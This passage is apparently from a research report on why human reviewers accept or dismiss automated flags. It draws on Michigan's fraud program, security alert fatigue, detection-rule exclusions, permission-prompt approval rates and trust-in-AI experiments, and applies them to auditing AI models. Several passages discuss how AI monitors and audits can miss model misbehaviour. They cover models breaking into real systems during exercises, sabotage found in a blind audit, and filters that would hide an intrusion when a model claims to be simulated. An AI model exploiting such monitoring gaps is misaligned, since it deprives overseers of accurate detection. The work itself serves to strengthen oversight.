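The clearest harm from accepting wrong flags occurred in the US state of Michigan, which used a computer program to identify fraud in unemployment benefit claims between October 2013 and August 2015. The program decided many cases by itself and passed others to staff. The state later reviewed the cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person hadn't appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency (2017) reported the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

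| How the state reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People often quote a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage, when the state had examined only some of the automated cases (Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016). Dale (2023), then director of the unemployment agency, still used it in an official letter after the final review.

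These percentages don't show that investigators halved the error rate, because the program may have referred a different kind of case to them, perhaps with stronger evidence or harder to decide. The review covered only people whom the state had penalized, so the table leaves out any flags that investigators rejected, and they may have stopped many false accusations. But the state later withdrew 44% of the flags that ended in a penalty after a referral, or about 10,000.

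*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017), an interim report, explains why a human check let many wrong fraud findings through. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases that involved staff and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter.

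Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Those wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so the person seems to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. An investigator who accepts the averaging rule will confirm the program's finding no matter how carefully they read the file. They would need a week-by-week record from the employer to discover the mistake, and the agency said employers were often reluctant to provide one.

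Missing information explained most of the other reversals. In 15% of all reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% it used information that had arrived after the original decision. A reversal didn't always mean that the accusation was false. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages when no employer supplied the weekly figures, and some of those claimants may have worked while they claimed benefits.

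The agency's final report gives a different main reason, which is that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. Both accounts can be true, because the interim figures cover only cases with staff involvement, while most of the reversals in the final review came from the computer-only group. However, the agency had an interest in showing that its program had been at least partly right. If the final account is accurate, many of the flags correctly identified an overpayment, and the state's mistake was to treat that as proof of intent to commit fraud. An AI auditor would make a similar mistake by treating a correct report that a model gave false information as proof that the model meant to deceive.

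In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone and left those decisions to trained staff. That change couldn't by itself correct the errors caused by averaging wages, because staff had also averaged wages, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. AI audits could have the same weakness if a judge model and a human reviewer score transcripts with the same written criteria. If the criteria treat every mention of a test as a sign of deception, a reviewer who applies them correctly will confirm the judge's false flags.

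## What happens to reviewers when most flags are false?

Michigan's investigators confirmed thousands of findings that the state later withdrew. Computer security analysts, by contrast, more often check one alert after another and find that nearly all of them are harmless. Because of this, and because they have little time for each alert, they begin to close familiar types by quick rules. Eventually someone adds a filter that hides those types, and it can hide a correct alert before anyone reviews it.

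Ndichu and colleagues describe alert fatigue with three measures: how many harmless alerts analysts treat as attacks, how many alerts nobody investigates, and how far analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the organization can tolerate. The evidence for falling accuracy comes mainly from analysts' own impressions. The survey also lists common ways of coping, such as suppressing alerts with broad rules and reading only those the tool rates as severe.

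### What security analysts say about their alerts

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organization's computers and networks for attacks. One lead analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. The figure is one person's estimate. In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, one reported a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another had found 50 legitimate alerts in 200.

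Designers accept many false alarms because they fear missing a real event. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which designers set the threshold so low that the slightest deviation from normal triggers an alarm.

Some employers make the problem worse by judging analysts on how many cases they close. Overloaded analysts don't always dismiss alerts, though. An engineer at a company that monitors other firms' networks said that most analysts are afraid not to report an alarm, so they pass many on to the customer. This clears the analysts' queue but leaves the customer to sort through the doubtful alerts.

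Alahmadi and colleagues also recount the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware, and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files, a common precaution among teams that distrust their alarms. The Minneapolis team may have taken no action because it distrusted the tool's alarms, but this is a guess.

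Reviewers' quick judgments can be correct even when they can't explain them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. An analyst who recognizes a harmless alarm without knowing why it is harmless may not notice when the reason no longer applies.

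### Fourteen million alerts and three attacks

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the alerts at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Its network monitoring tool raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020. It averaged between 24,000 and 25,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022, and the researchers sorted the alerts from this second period by cause.

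| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attempted attacks that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Correct matches with a harmless explanation | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

An automatic system handled 45% of these alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a security team of nine. If all nine had worked eight hours every day and done nothing else, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert. Analysts can deal with many alerts in groups, but they couldn't have investigated each one.

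The 0.01% figure overstates how common successful attacks were, because all 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and one attack accounted for 1,101 of them. In that attack, the first alert came two minutes after the attacker got in, at 3:42 in the morning, and an analyst recognized the attack about three and a half hours later. The same attacker had scanned the network a month earlier and set off five alerts that attracted no attention. Those alerts were correct, but the centre received millions of alerts about scans that led to nothing.

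In another of the three attacks, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. The attack raised only one of that day's 24,921 alerts, but the centre caught it. The team had written a rule for this kind of attack after the network tool missed an earlier one. A team can therefore still notice a correct alert among many harmless ones, especially if it has a specific reason to look for it.

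Human reviewers at AI companies probably see far fewer flags than this. OpenAI's monitor raised fewer than seven moderate-severity alerts a day, though a long transcript can take much more than 19 seconds to read. Software does most of the sorting in such audits, so the quick rules and filters are more likely to be in an AI model's instructions than in a tired analyst's habits.

### Accurate alerts with innocent explanations

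The largest group in the Illinois data is what security analysts call benign triggers. The tool has correctly found what it was looking for, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a tool may accurately report an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because an old system needs it. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer that sold a piece of furniture with "drop table" in its name. Those words are also a command for deleting data, so the sales set off alarms for a database attack. The team couldn't switch the alarm off because it might also catch a real attack.

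At the Illinois centre, the most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. Companies hired to test the network's defences set off another 2.7 million alerts.

A more accurate detector wouldn't necessarily remove such alerts, because the data it reads often doesn't include the fact that makes the activity harmless. AI audits can produce the same kind of flag. If reviewers repeatedly found that a model was aware of being tested but didn't behave differently because of it, they would learn to close such flags as accurate but harmless. But a flag could have the same wording when the awareness did change the model's behaviour.

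The security exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems show how an innocent explanation can fail. The models' task was to attack, so an alert about an attack would normally have been a false alarm, and a reviewer could have recognized a real break-in only by checking where the target system was. When a familiar flag has a standard innocent explanation, the quickest useful check is often whether that explanation is true in the case at hand.

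Alahmadi and colleagues recommend counting benign triggers separately from false alarms. If a team records both as "false positives", its tool looks less accurate than it is, and reviewers may trust the tool less when it flags something new.

### How exclusions accumulate

When a team tires of false flags from a harmless event, it can add an exclusion, a condition under which the detection rule raises no flag. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied what happens to exclusions after they are added, using SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organizations copy into their own systems.

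One of its rules raises an alert when certain scheduled tasks disappear from a Windows computer or stop running, including those of the antivirus program Defender. An attacker might remove them to weaken the computer's protection. But Defender's upgrades also delete and recreate its tasks, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022, a maintainer changed the rule to ignore removals by the computer's own account. This stops the upgrade alerts, but the rule would also miss an attacker who removed the tasks through that account.

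Over nine years, maintainers made 8,234 revisions that changed the logic of a rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that withdrew them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up covering less than before and 37 covered more. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. When maintainers removed one, they usually did so within a year.

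An exclusion is riskier if no other rule in the collection covers the same attack technique. The study found no sign that maintainers gave priority to revisiting these exclusions. Of the 71 riskier exclusions, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) where another rule covered the technique. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 71 cases in the first group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

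Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they remove the evidence that would lead someone to reconsider them. A maintainer usually looks at a rule again because it has raised an alert. After an exclusion, the rule still raises other alerts and seems to work, but the excluded activity no longer produces alerts for anyone to review. The researchers didn't test this explanation, though it is consistent with removals becoming rare after the first year.

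An exclusion may stay broad even when it comes with a warning. Another rule flags programs that load a Windows component used in backups, because ransomware often loads it just before encrypting files. Maintainers added 27 exclusions to this rule. Of these, 24 remain, and the other three were only rewritten in a slightly different form. One current exclusion covers everything in the "Program Files" folder, where most Windows software is installed. The rule includes a comment that users should replace the folder with the specific programs they use, but the public version hasn't changed in three and a half years. If an organization copies the rule without making that change, the rule won't flag any program in that folder.

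A long-lasting exclusion may still be correct, since Defender's upgrades are as harmless now as in 2022. The study can't show which exclusions hide real attacks. It covers a public collection, and a team running the rules on its own network may review them more often. To check the method, one author examined 120 revisions by hand. About a fifth couldn't be classified, and among the rest, 83% of the exclusions the software had identified were genuine.

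Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. Of those that name a file or folder, 64% would apply to any program that used the right filename, even one without special privileges. An AI audit could have a similar weakness if its monitor were set to ignore transcripts in which the model says it is in a simulation. Such a filter would have hidden the Mythos 5 intrusion, and it can fail even when the model isn't trying to evade it, because the model may sincerely but wrongly believe it is in a simulation.

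### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's models write and run software, has a manual mode that asks the user for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow almost any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that many users set up such rules for convenience.

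Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

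Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the approvals, even though the decline looks like fatigue. If testers had blocked the command 17% of the time throughout, about 179 of them would have blocked it instead of 143. More than 80% approved it even early on, perhaps because they had learned in earlier work that such requests are routine. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized how late each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

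The testers had little reason to protect the computer, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests that most of them were recognizable as dangerous.

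These were routine permission requests, not flags, and nothing warned the tester that this particular command might be harmful. The experiment therefore measures whether people pay attention, not whether they disbelieve a warning. A reviewer who receives a flag at least knows that a tool has found something suspicious. The results apply more directly to a reviewer who approves a long series of AI-written summaries, one of which describes a serious fault in the same tone as the rest.

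Users look more closely at some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections are probably about what the user wants rather than safety, but they show that these users don't approve everything by reflex.

### False alarms in the laboratory

When an alarm is often false, people may stop responding to it, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites research by Breznitz to support the claim that people tend to ignore a system with too many false alarms. But the evidence is mixed. In some driving-simulator studies, false alarms made people less likely to respond to a warning, while in others the response was similar whatever the false-alarm rate.

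Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not taking precautions when it is silent. In Meyer's analysis, a rational person's compliance depends only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and their reliance only on how often nothing is wrong when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the trials. Some students had no help, while others had an aid that sounded an alarm. One version of the aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so 56% of its alarms were correct. Another version never gave a false alarm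 but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Students with the first version still responded to 93% of its correct alarms, compared with 96% for students whose aid never made a mistake. They also responded to 35% of the false alarms. The false alarms therefore hadn't taught these students to ignore the aid, but the students were worse at telling failures from normal readings than those with no aid. They also did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they no longer trusted the aid's silence and kept looking at the gauge. A tool can thus harm a reviewer's other work even if the reviewer still responds to its flags.

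In this experiment, more than half of the alarms were correct, and the students knew beforehand what kind of mistake their aid would make. So the experiment can't show what people do when only one alert in thousands matters.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, a later experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, tested an aid that could both raise false alarms and miss threats. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after seeing either a red cue, which meant "threat", or a green cue, which meant "no threat". In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, but the red cue was right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students in the group with the less accurate red cue gave no weight to the green cue either.

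### How reviewers adapt to rare problems

People also change how much evidence they require when real problems become more or less common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) selected mammograms of 758 women from ordinary Swedish screening. Most women screened are healthy, but half of those in the sample had cancer. Three radiologists examined the images again without knowing that proportion.

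| | Original screening | Sample in which half had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by at least one reader | 258 (34%) | 444 (59%) |
| Women with cancer recalled | 232 of 379 (61%) | 307 of 379 (81%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 6 of 379 (2%) | 124 of 379 (33%) |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study readers gradually realized that cancer was common and became more willing to recall women. Calculations from signal detection theory support this, with the criterion falling from about +0.9 to −0.2. But sensitivity also falls, from about 2.4 to 1.3, so the readers were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Unlike the original readers, they could not use earlier images or patient histories. They were also different people, and none of their decisions would send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests. Any of these differences may have contributed to the change.

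An experiment in computer security comes closer to isolating the effect of prevalence. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports that Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real threats and another on alarms of which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group that had trained on more threats caught more threats and made fewer false alarms. If training had changed only how much evidence people required to call something a threat, that group would have made more false alarms. People trained on rare threats may have seen too few examples to learn what a threat looks like.

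An AI auditor who has spent months on flags that turned out to be false would probably require more evidence before accepting a new one, and might also have had little practice in recognizing real faults. Someone who has practised only on models with planted faults may instead be too ready to find a fault in a model that has none.

### Is it reasonable to ignore a poor alarm?

Much of what looks like fatigue may be a sensible response by reviewers who have learned that a noisy tool's flags are usually false. The Illinois team couldn't investigate every alert, and the base rate was so low that most of that effort would have been wasted.

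The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment behaved largely as this explanation predicts. They checked the gauge themselves and followed far more of the correct alarms than the false ones. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits too, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next to be harmless. Fatigue and reasonable learning would both lower the blocking rate. An experimenter could separate them by telling testers at the start how rare dangerous commands are, so they would have less to learn during the session.

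But people also depart from the rational standard in ways this explanation doesn't cover. In Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, participants who came to distrust the red cue also distrusted the green cue, which hadn't become less accurate. Participants in every group would have scored better by just following the cues, even when 95% of the red cues were right. They gave good alarms too little weight, so their response to poor alarms can't simply be a correct estimate of quality. Dutt and colleagues' participants lost skill as well as willingness to call something a threat. The SigmaHQ maintainers' individual exclusions were mostly sensible, but there is no sign that they reviewed them according to how much harm a mistake would do.

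A reviewer can also misjudge an unusual flag by relying on the tool's overall accuracy, which is a fair guide to typical flags but may be a poor guide to unusual ones. In the Illinois data, each of the three attacks produced a rare combination of alert types on the affected computer. An analyst who closed those alerts because nearly all of the centre's alerts were harmless would have judged them by the record of ordinary scans, which were quite different. Similarly, in his blind audit at Anthropic, Bowman found much of the evidence of sabotage through a score for bizarre behaviour.

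Three attacks are too few to establish that rare alerts are usually important, and Yang and colleagues chose which measures to show partly by how well those measures separated the attacks. Rare alerts can also come from new but harmless software. Still, having good reason to close a thousand familiar flags quickly doesn't give a reviewer reason to close an unfamiliar one just as quickly.

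## What makes a reviewer lean towards belief or disbelief?

A tool's record of false alarms explains only part of how people treat its flags. The German radiologists in PRAIM saw few alerts and still rejected about half of them, while the students who used HAAC agreed with nearly all of the detector's labels. The two groups differed in what they already believed, what else they could check and how much work it took to disagree. These differences help explain why some studies find too much trust in machines and others too little.

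### Harsh and generous mistakes

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list that marked each one right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. The proposed grade was always wrong, either too harsh for a student who had four right answers and deserved an 8, or too generous for one who had one right answer and deserved a 2. Each teacher then entered their own grade.

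| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's proposal | Average distance, AI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The harsh grade of 5 was 3 points from the fair grade, and teachers removed about half of that error on average. They removed less when they thought an AI had made the error. The raw difference was 0.2 points, or 14%, and Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and region. For generous grades, the source made no significant difference, though that estimate is imprecise. In an analysis of both scenarios together, the AI label mattered significantly more for harsh grades.

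The reason for the difference is less clear. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." But the teachers rated the grader only after entering their own grade, and they rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The effect seemed strongest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. Because every proposed grade was wrong, the experiment can't show whether teachers would also accept a correct harsh grade more readily from an AI.

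A flag resembles a harsh grade because a reviewer who accepts it has to think less of the work. If auditors behaved like the teachers, they would accept a false flag more readily from a tool than from a colleague. But the teachers had the correct answer in front of them, and they could accept a harsh grade by doing nothing, while accepting a flag usually starts more work. Strictness may also look like rigour in an AI grader that could have been lenient, but less so in a tool that only raises flags. A report that an audit found no problems is more like a generous grade, and when grades were generous, the teachers treated the AI much as they treated a colleague.

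People don't always defer to the harsher verdict. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, and were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

### Advice that contradicts a first judgement

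Health Education England's guide for clinicians, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI-assisted CRDM*, uses "rejection bias" to mean dismissing an AI's recommendation without proper thought because it contradicts intuition. The largest body of evidence on such contradictions is in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Some diagnosed skin lesions, and others looked for fake videos or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again.

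When the AI contradicted a person's first choice, the person switched in 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. If switching to correct advice counts as a hit and switching to wrong advice as a false alarm, sensitivity is only about 0.4 and the criterion is about +0.6. This means people could barely tell good contradictions from bad ones and were reluctant to accept either. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, but because people mostly kept their first answer, they ended up right in about 52%.

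Berger and colleagues also looked at what a second person chose for the same case without seeing the AI's advice. This person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements in which it was right, and in 53% of those in which it was wrong. Commitment to a first answer may explain some of the gap between 71% and 34%, but it can't explain all of it, because the people in the 34% figure had just got the case wrong on their own, and some may have lacked the skill to see why the AI was right.

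People resist an AI's answer more when they are confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 27 people and found that the odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, even after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right.

Professionals show a similar pattern. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with recommendations from a mock AI. Participants were more likely to trust and accept a recommendation that matched their own first diagnosis, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of one that didn't. Someone with good grounds for a diagnosis should think that a source that contradicts it is probably wrong. But doubting the source becomes a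 mistake when the first judgement is less reliable than the person believes, as it was for many people in Berger and colleagues' data.

An AI tool can mislead experts by agreeing with their mistakes. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, and they followed the AI's recommendation more closely when it repeated their own error. An auditor who misses a fault in a transcript could likewise take false comfort from learning that the tool found nothing.

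*People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults fictional conversations where a nurse or an AI gave health advice. All the advice was medically accurate, but some of it was counterintuitive. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the expected advice at 3.46 on average and the counterintuitive advice at 3.12. That gap is nearly as large as the one between a human nurse (3.53) and an AI nurse (3.13). Participants discounted counterintuitive advice more when it was about whether to seek emergency care for chest discomfort, where ignoring it could do more harm, than when it was about eating eggs. However, they only rated advice to an imaginary patient, and might behave differently with their own health at risk.

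People don't always resist an AI that contradicts them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. Those who began furthest from the AI's ranking moved furthest towards it, even though they rated its advice as less right. But they also had the most room to move, and they moved no larger a share of that distance than the others did. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' face-judging experiment also moved a long way towards an AI's judgement when it contradicted a firm belief.

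Participants had little professional knowledge to defend in either task. Resistance seems to grow with the expertise people think they have. In the stock experiment, 52% of the less experienced investors changed their ranking, compared with 39% of the more experienced, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Distrust of AI

People who distrust AI in general check its work differently. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and asked each to judge whether ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted were correct. The researchers had planted the errors, and they scored the workers' judgments of the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation.

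The more sceptical half of the workers caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor a run of three wrong figures at the start made a clear difference.

Four of the seven figures were wrong, which favoured doubters. A worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for one who accepted them all. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, the same scepticism could have lowered accuracy. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

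Distrust may affect people's judgments by making them check the AI's claims. A participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Across that study, people who reported relying on the AI agreed with it more often, but within each of the three conditions reported separately, they agreed with it less often, so the link is uncertain.

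The Greek teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet corrected its harsh grades less than a colleague's. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Beck and colleagues, who compared people with different attitudes, because the headline result for teachers compares two labels, AI and colleague. The most distrustful teachers could still have corrected the AI more than other teachers did.

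An audit also involves two AI systems, the tool and the model it examines. The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' study doubted the AI whose work they were checking. An auditor with the same doubts about the examined model would be more inclined to accept a flag, while one who doubts the tool would be more inclined to dismiss it. You therefore couldn't predict which way auditors would lean by asking them only whether they trust AI.

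### Expecting a capable system to be right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who knew that the GPT-4 answers they were evaluating were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability that each was correct, read GPT-4's answer, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate.

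After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for correct ones. Someone who weighs evidence well should on average become less confident in a wrong answer, unless the sources they find are misleading too. Participants' final answers were right about 74% of the time, roughly what they would have achieved by copying GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time.

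Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer, but these brought no overall improvement. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

One participant, explaining why they had become surer of a wrong answer, said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But failing to find a contradiction supports an answer only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong, and a layperson with 20 minutes to research a question about surgery may well miss it. An auditor who feels reassured after a flag because a few more transcripts look ordinary could be making the same mistake.

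Recchia and colleagues argue that this bias could affect judgements of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals people intend. Evaluators who have seen a model do well at many tasks may assume that it is trustworthy. They would then find a flag about deception implausible and dismiss it. The experiment didn't test this, since the participants were laypeople judging answers to questions. But evaluators may start out trusting a current model much more than anyone had reason to trust the experiment's system, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

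### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records, including a family's history with child welfare services and the courts, to calculate a risk score between 1 and 20. If a child's risk of being removed from home scored 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation. A worker who wanted to close such a case needed a supervisor's approval.

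A fault in the tool made some of its database queries return zero instead of the real value, so it showed workers wrong scores, although most were close to the right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using records of 11,802 reports.

The workers took notice of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases. But they still closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory. They investigated 66% of all labelled cases, and 57% of those labelled only because of the fault.

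Workers were even better at spotting risk that the tool had missed. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good, since more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

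The workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They showed no clear sign of correcting these except at the top of the scale, where they still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Some of those cases probably warranted investigation anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of all reports. But a score that is too high is the closest match to a false flag, and the evidence that workers correct such scores is weaker.

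### What the call workers could see

The workers knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still held the values the tool had misread. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Because they had evidence that hadn't passed through the tool, they could avoid following a wrong score without knowing it was wrong.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores, so the workers seem to have corrected individual cases without finding out what was wrong with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the tool's inputs might have helped workers discover the fault, or might have discouraged them from opening the original records.

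The study analyzes real past decisions, so it can't separate the effect of the records from that of the workers' training. Some scores also changed on recalculation because the records had changed as a case developed, so the new scores could include facts that nobody had at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to have mattered less than the fault.

When a flag concerns what a model did, an auditor can similarly consult the full transcript, the files the model changed and the test's instructions, which all exist independently of the tool. Such material was enough to check the flag in Anthropic's browser-game example. An auditor who receives only an AI-written summary loses this advantage, much as a call worker would if they saw only the score.

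When a flag concerns a model's internal state, the nearest equivalent to the county's records is the model's activations. Before interpretability tools arrived, no auditor had learned to judge activations by eye as the call workers had learned to judge reports. Auditors may therefore be much less able than call workers to correct a wrong flag, unless it implies something about behaviour that a test could check. Nobody seems to have measured this.

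Evidence helps only if the reviewer can interpret it. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of errors in which the AI had supposedly mistyped a number, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a number from the wrong cell. But they caught only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognize without understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though the rules were on the screen. The Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers but still left much of the error in each mistaken grade uncorrected.

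### The effort of disagreeing

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type the value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people demand more evidence before they disagreed.

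In an audit, the result depends on which decision takes more work. A reviewer who can dismiss a flag with one click but has to write a report to accept it has a reason to dismiss it. HAAC's drafted reports removed most of the work of accepting a flag. Requiring reviewers to give a specific reason for every dismissal would probably reduce wrong dismissals, but it could increase wrong acceptances unless they also had to give a reason for accepting. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is wrong and another make the corrections, so that the first group gains nothing by agreeing with the AI.

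Reviewers don't always choose the option that takes less effort. In Allegheny, call workers had to ask a supervisor before closing a case labeled mandatory, and they still closed about a third of these cases. They might have closed more without that rule, but the study can't show how many. The call workers also had to consider a child's safety and a family's privacy, while an online worker lost almost nothing by getting an emissions figure wrong.

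### Why the studies disagree

The studies that find too little trust mostly involve people who judged a case first and knew something about the subject, such as the radiologists in PRAIM. Those that find too much trust often involve people who saw the machine's answer alongside the case, like the teachers, or who couldn't judge the matter themselves, like the laypeople researching surgery. The choice of cases also affects what a study can detect. The teacher experiment contained only wrong grades, so it could detect too much trust but not too little.

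The same auditor may therefore resist a flag about a transcript they have read closely and defer to one about activations they can't interpret. The ratings in the table apply to the settings the researchers studied, and the evidence for every factor is weaker in audits of AI models.

| Factor | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is harsh and comes from an AI | Towards belief | Moderate. Goulas and colleagues ran a large randomized experiment, but with one decision per teacher and only wrong grades. |
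| The advice contradicts the person's first judgement | Usually towards disbelief, especially among confident people and experts | Fairly strong. Berger and colleagues found it across ten datasets, but Rahman and colleagues found large shifts towards an AI that argued its case. |
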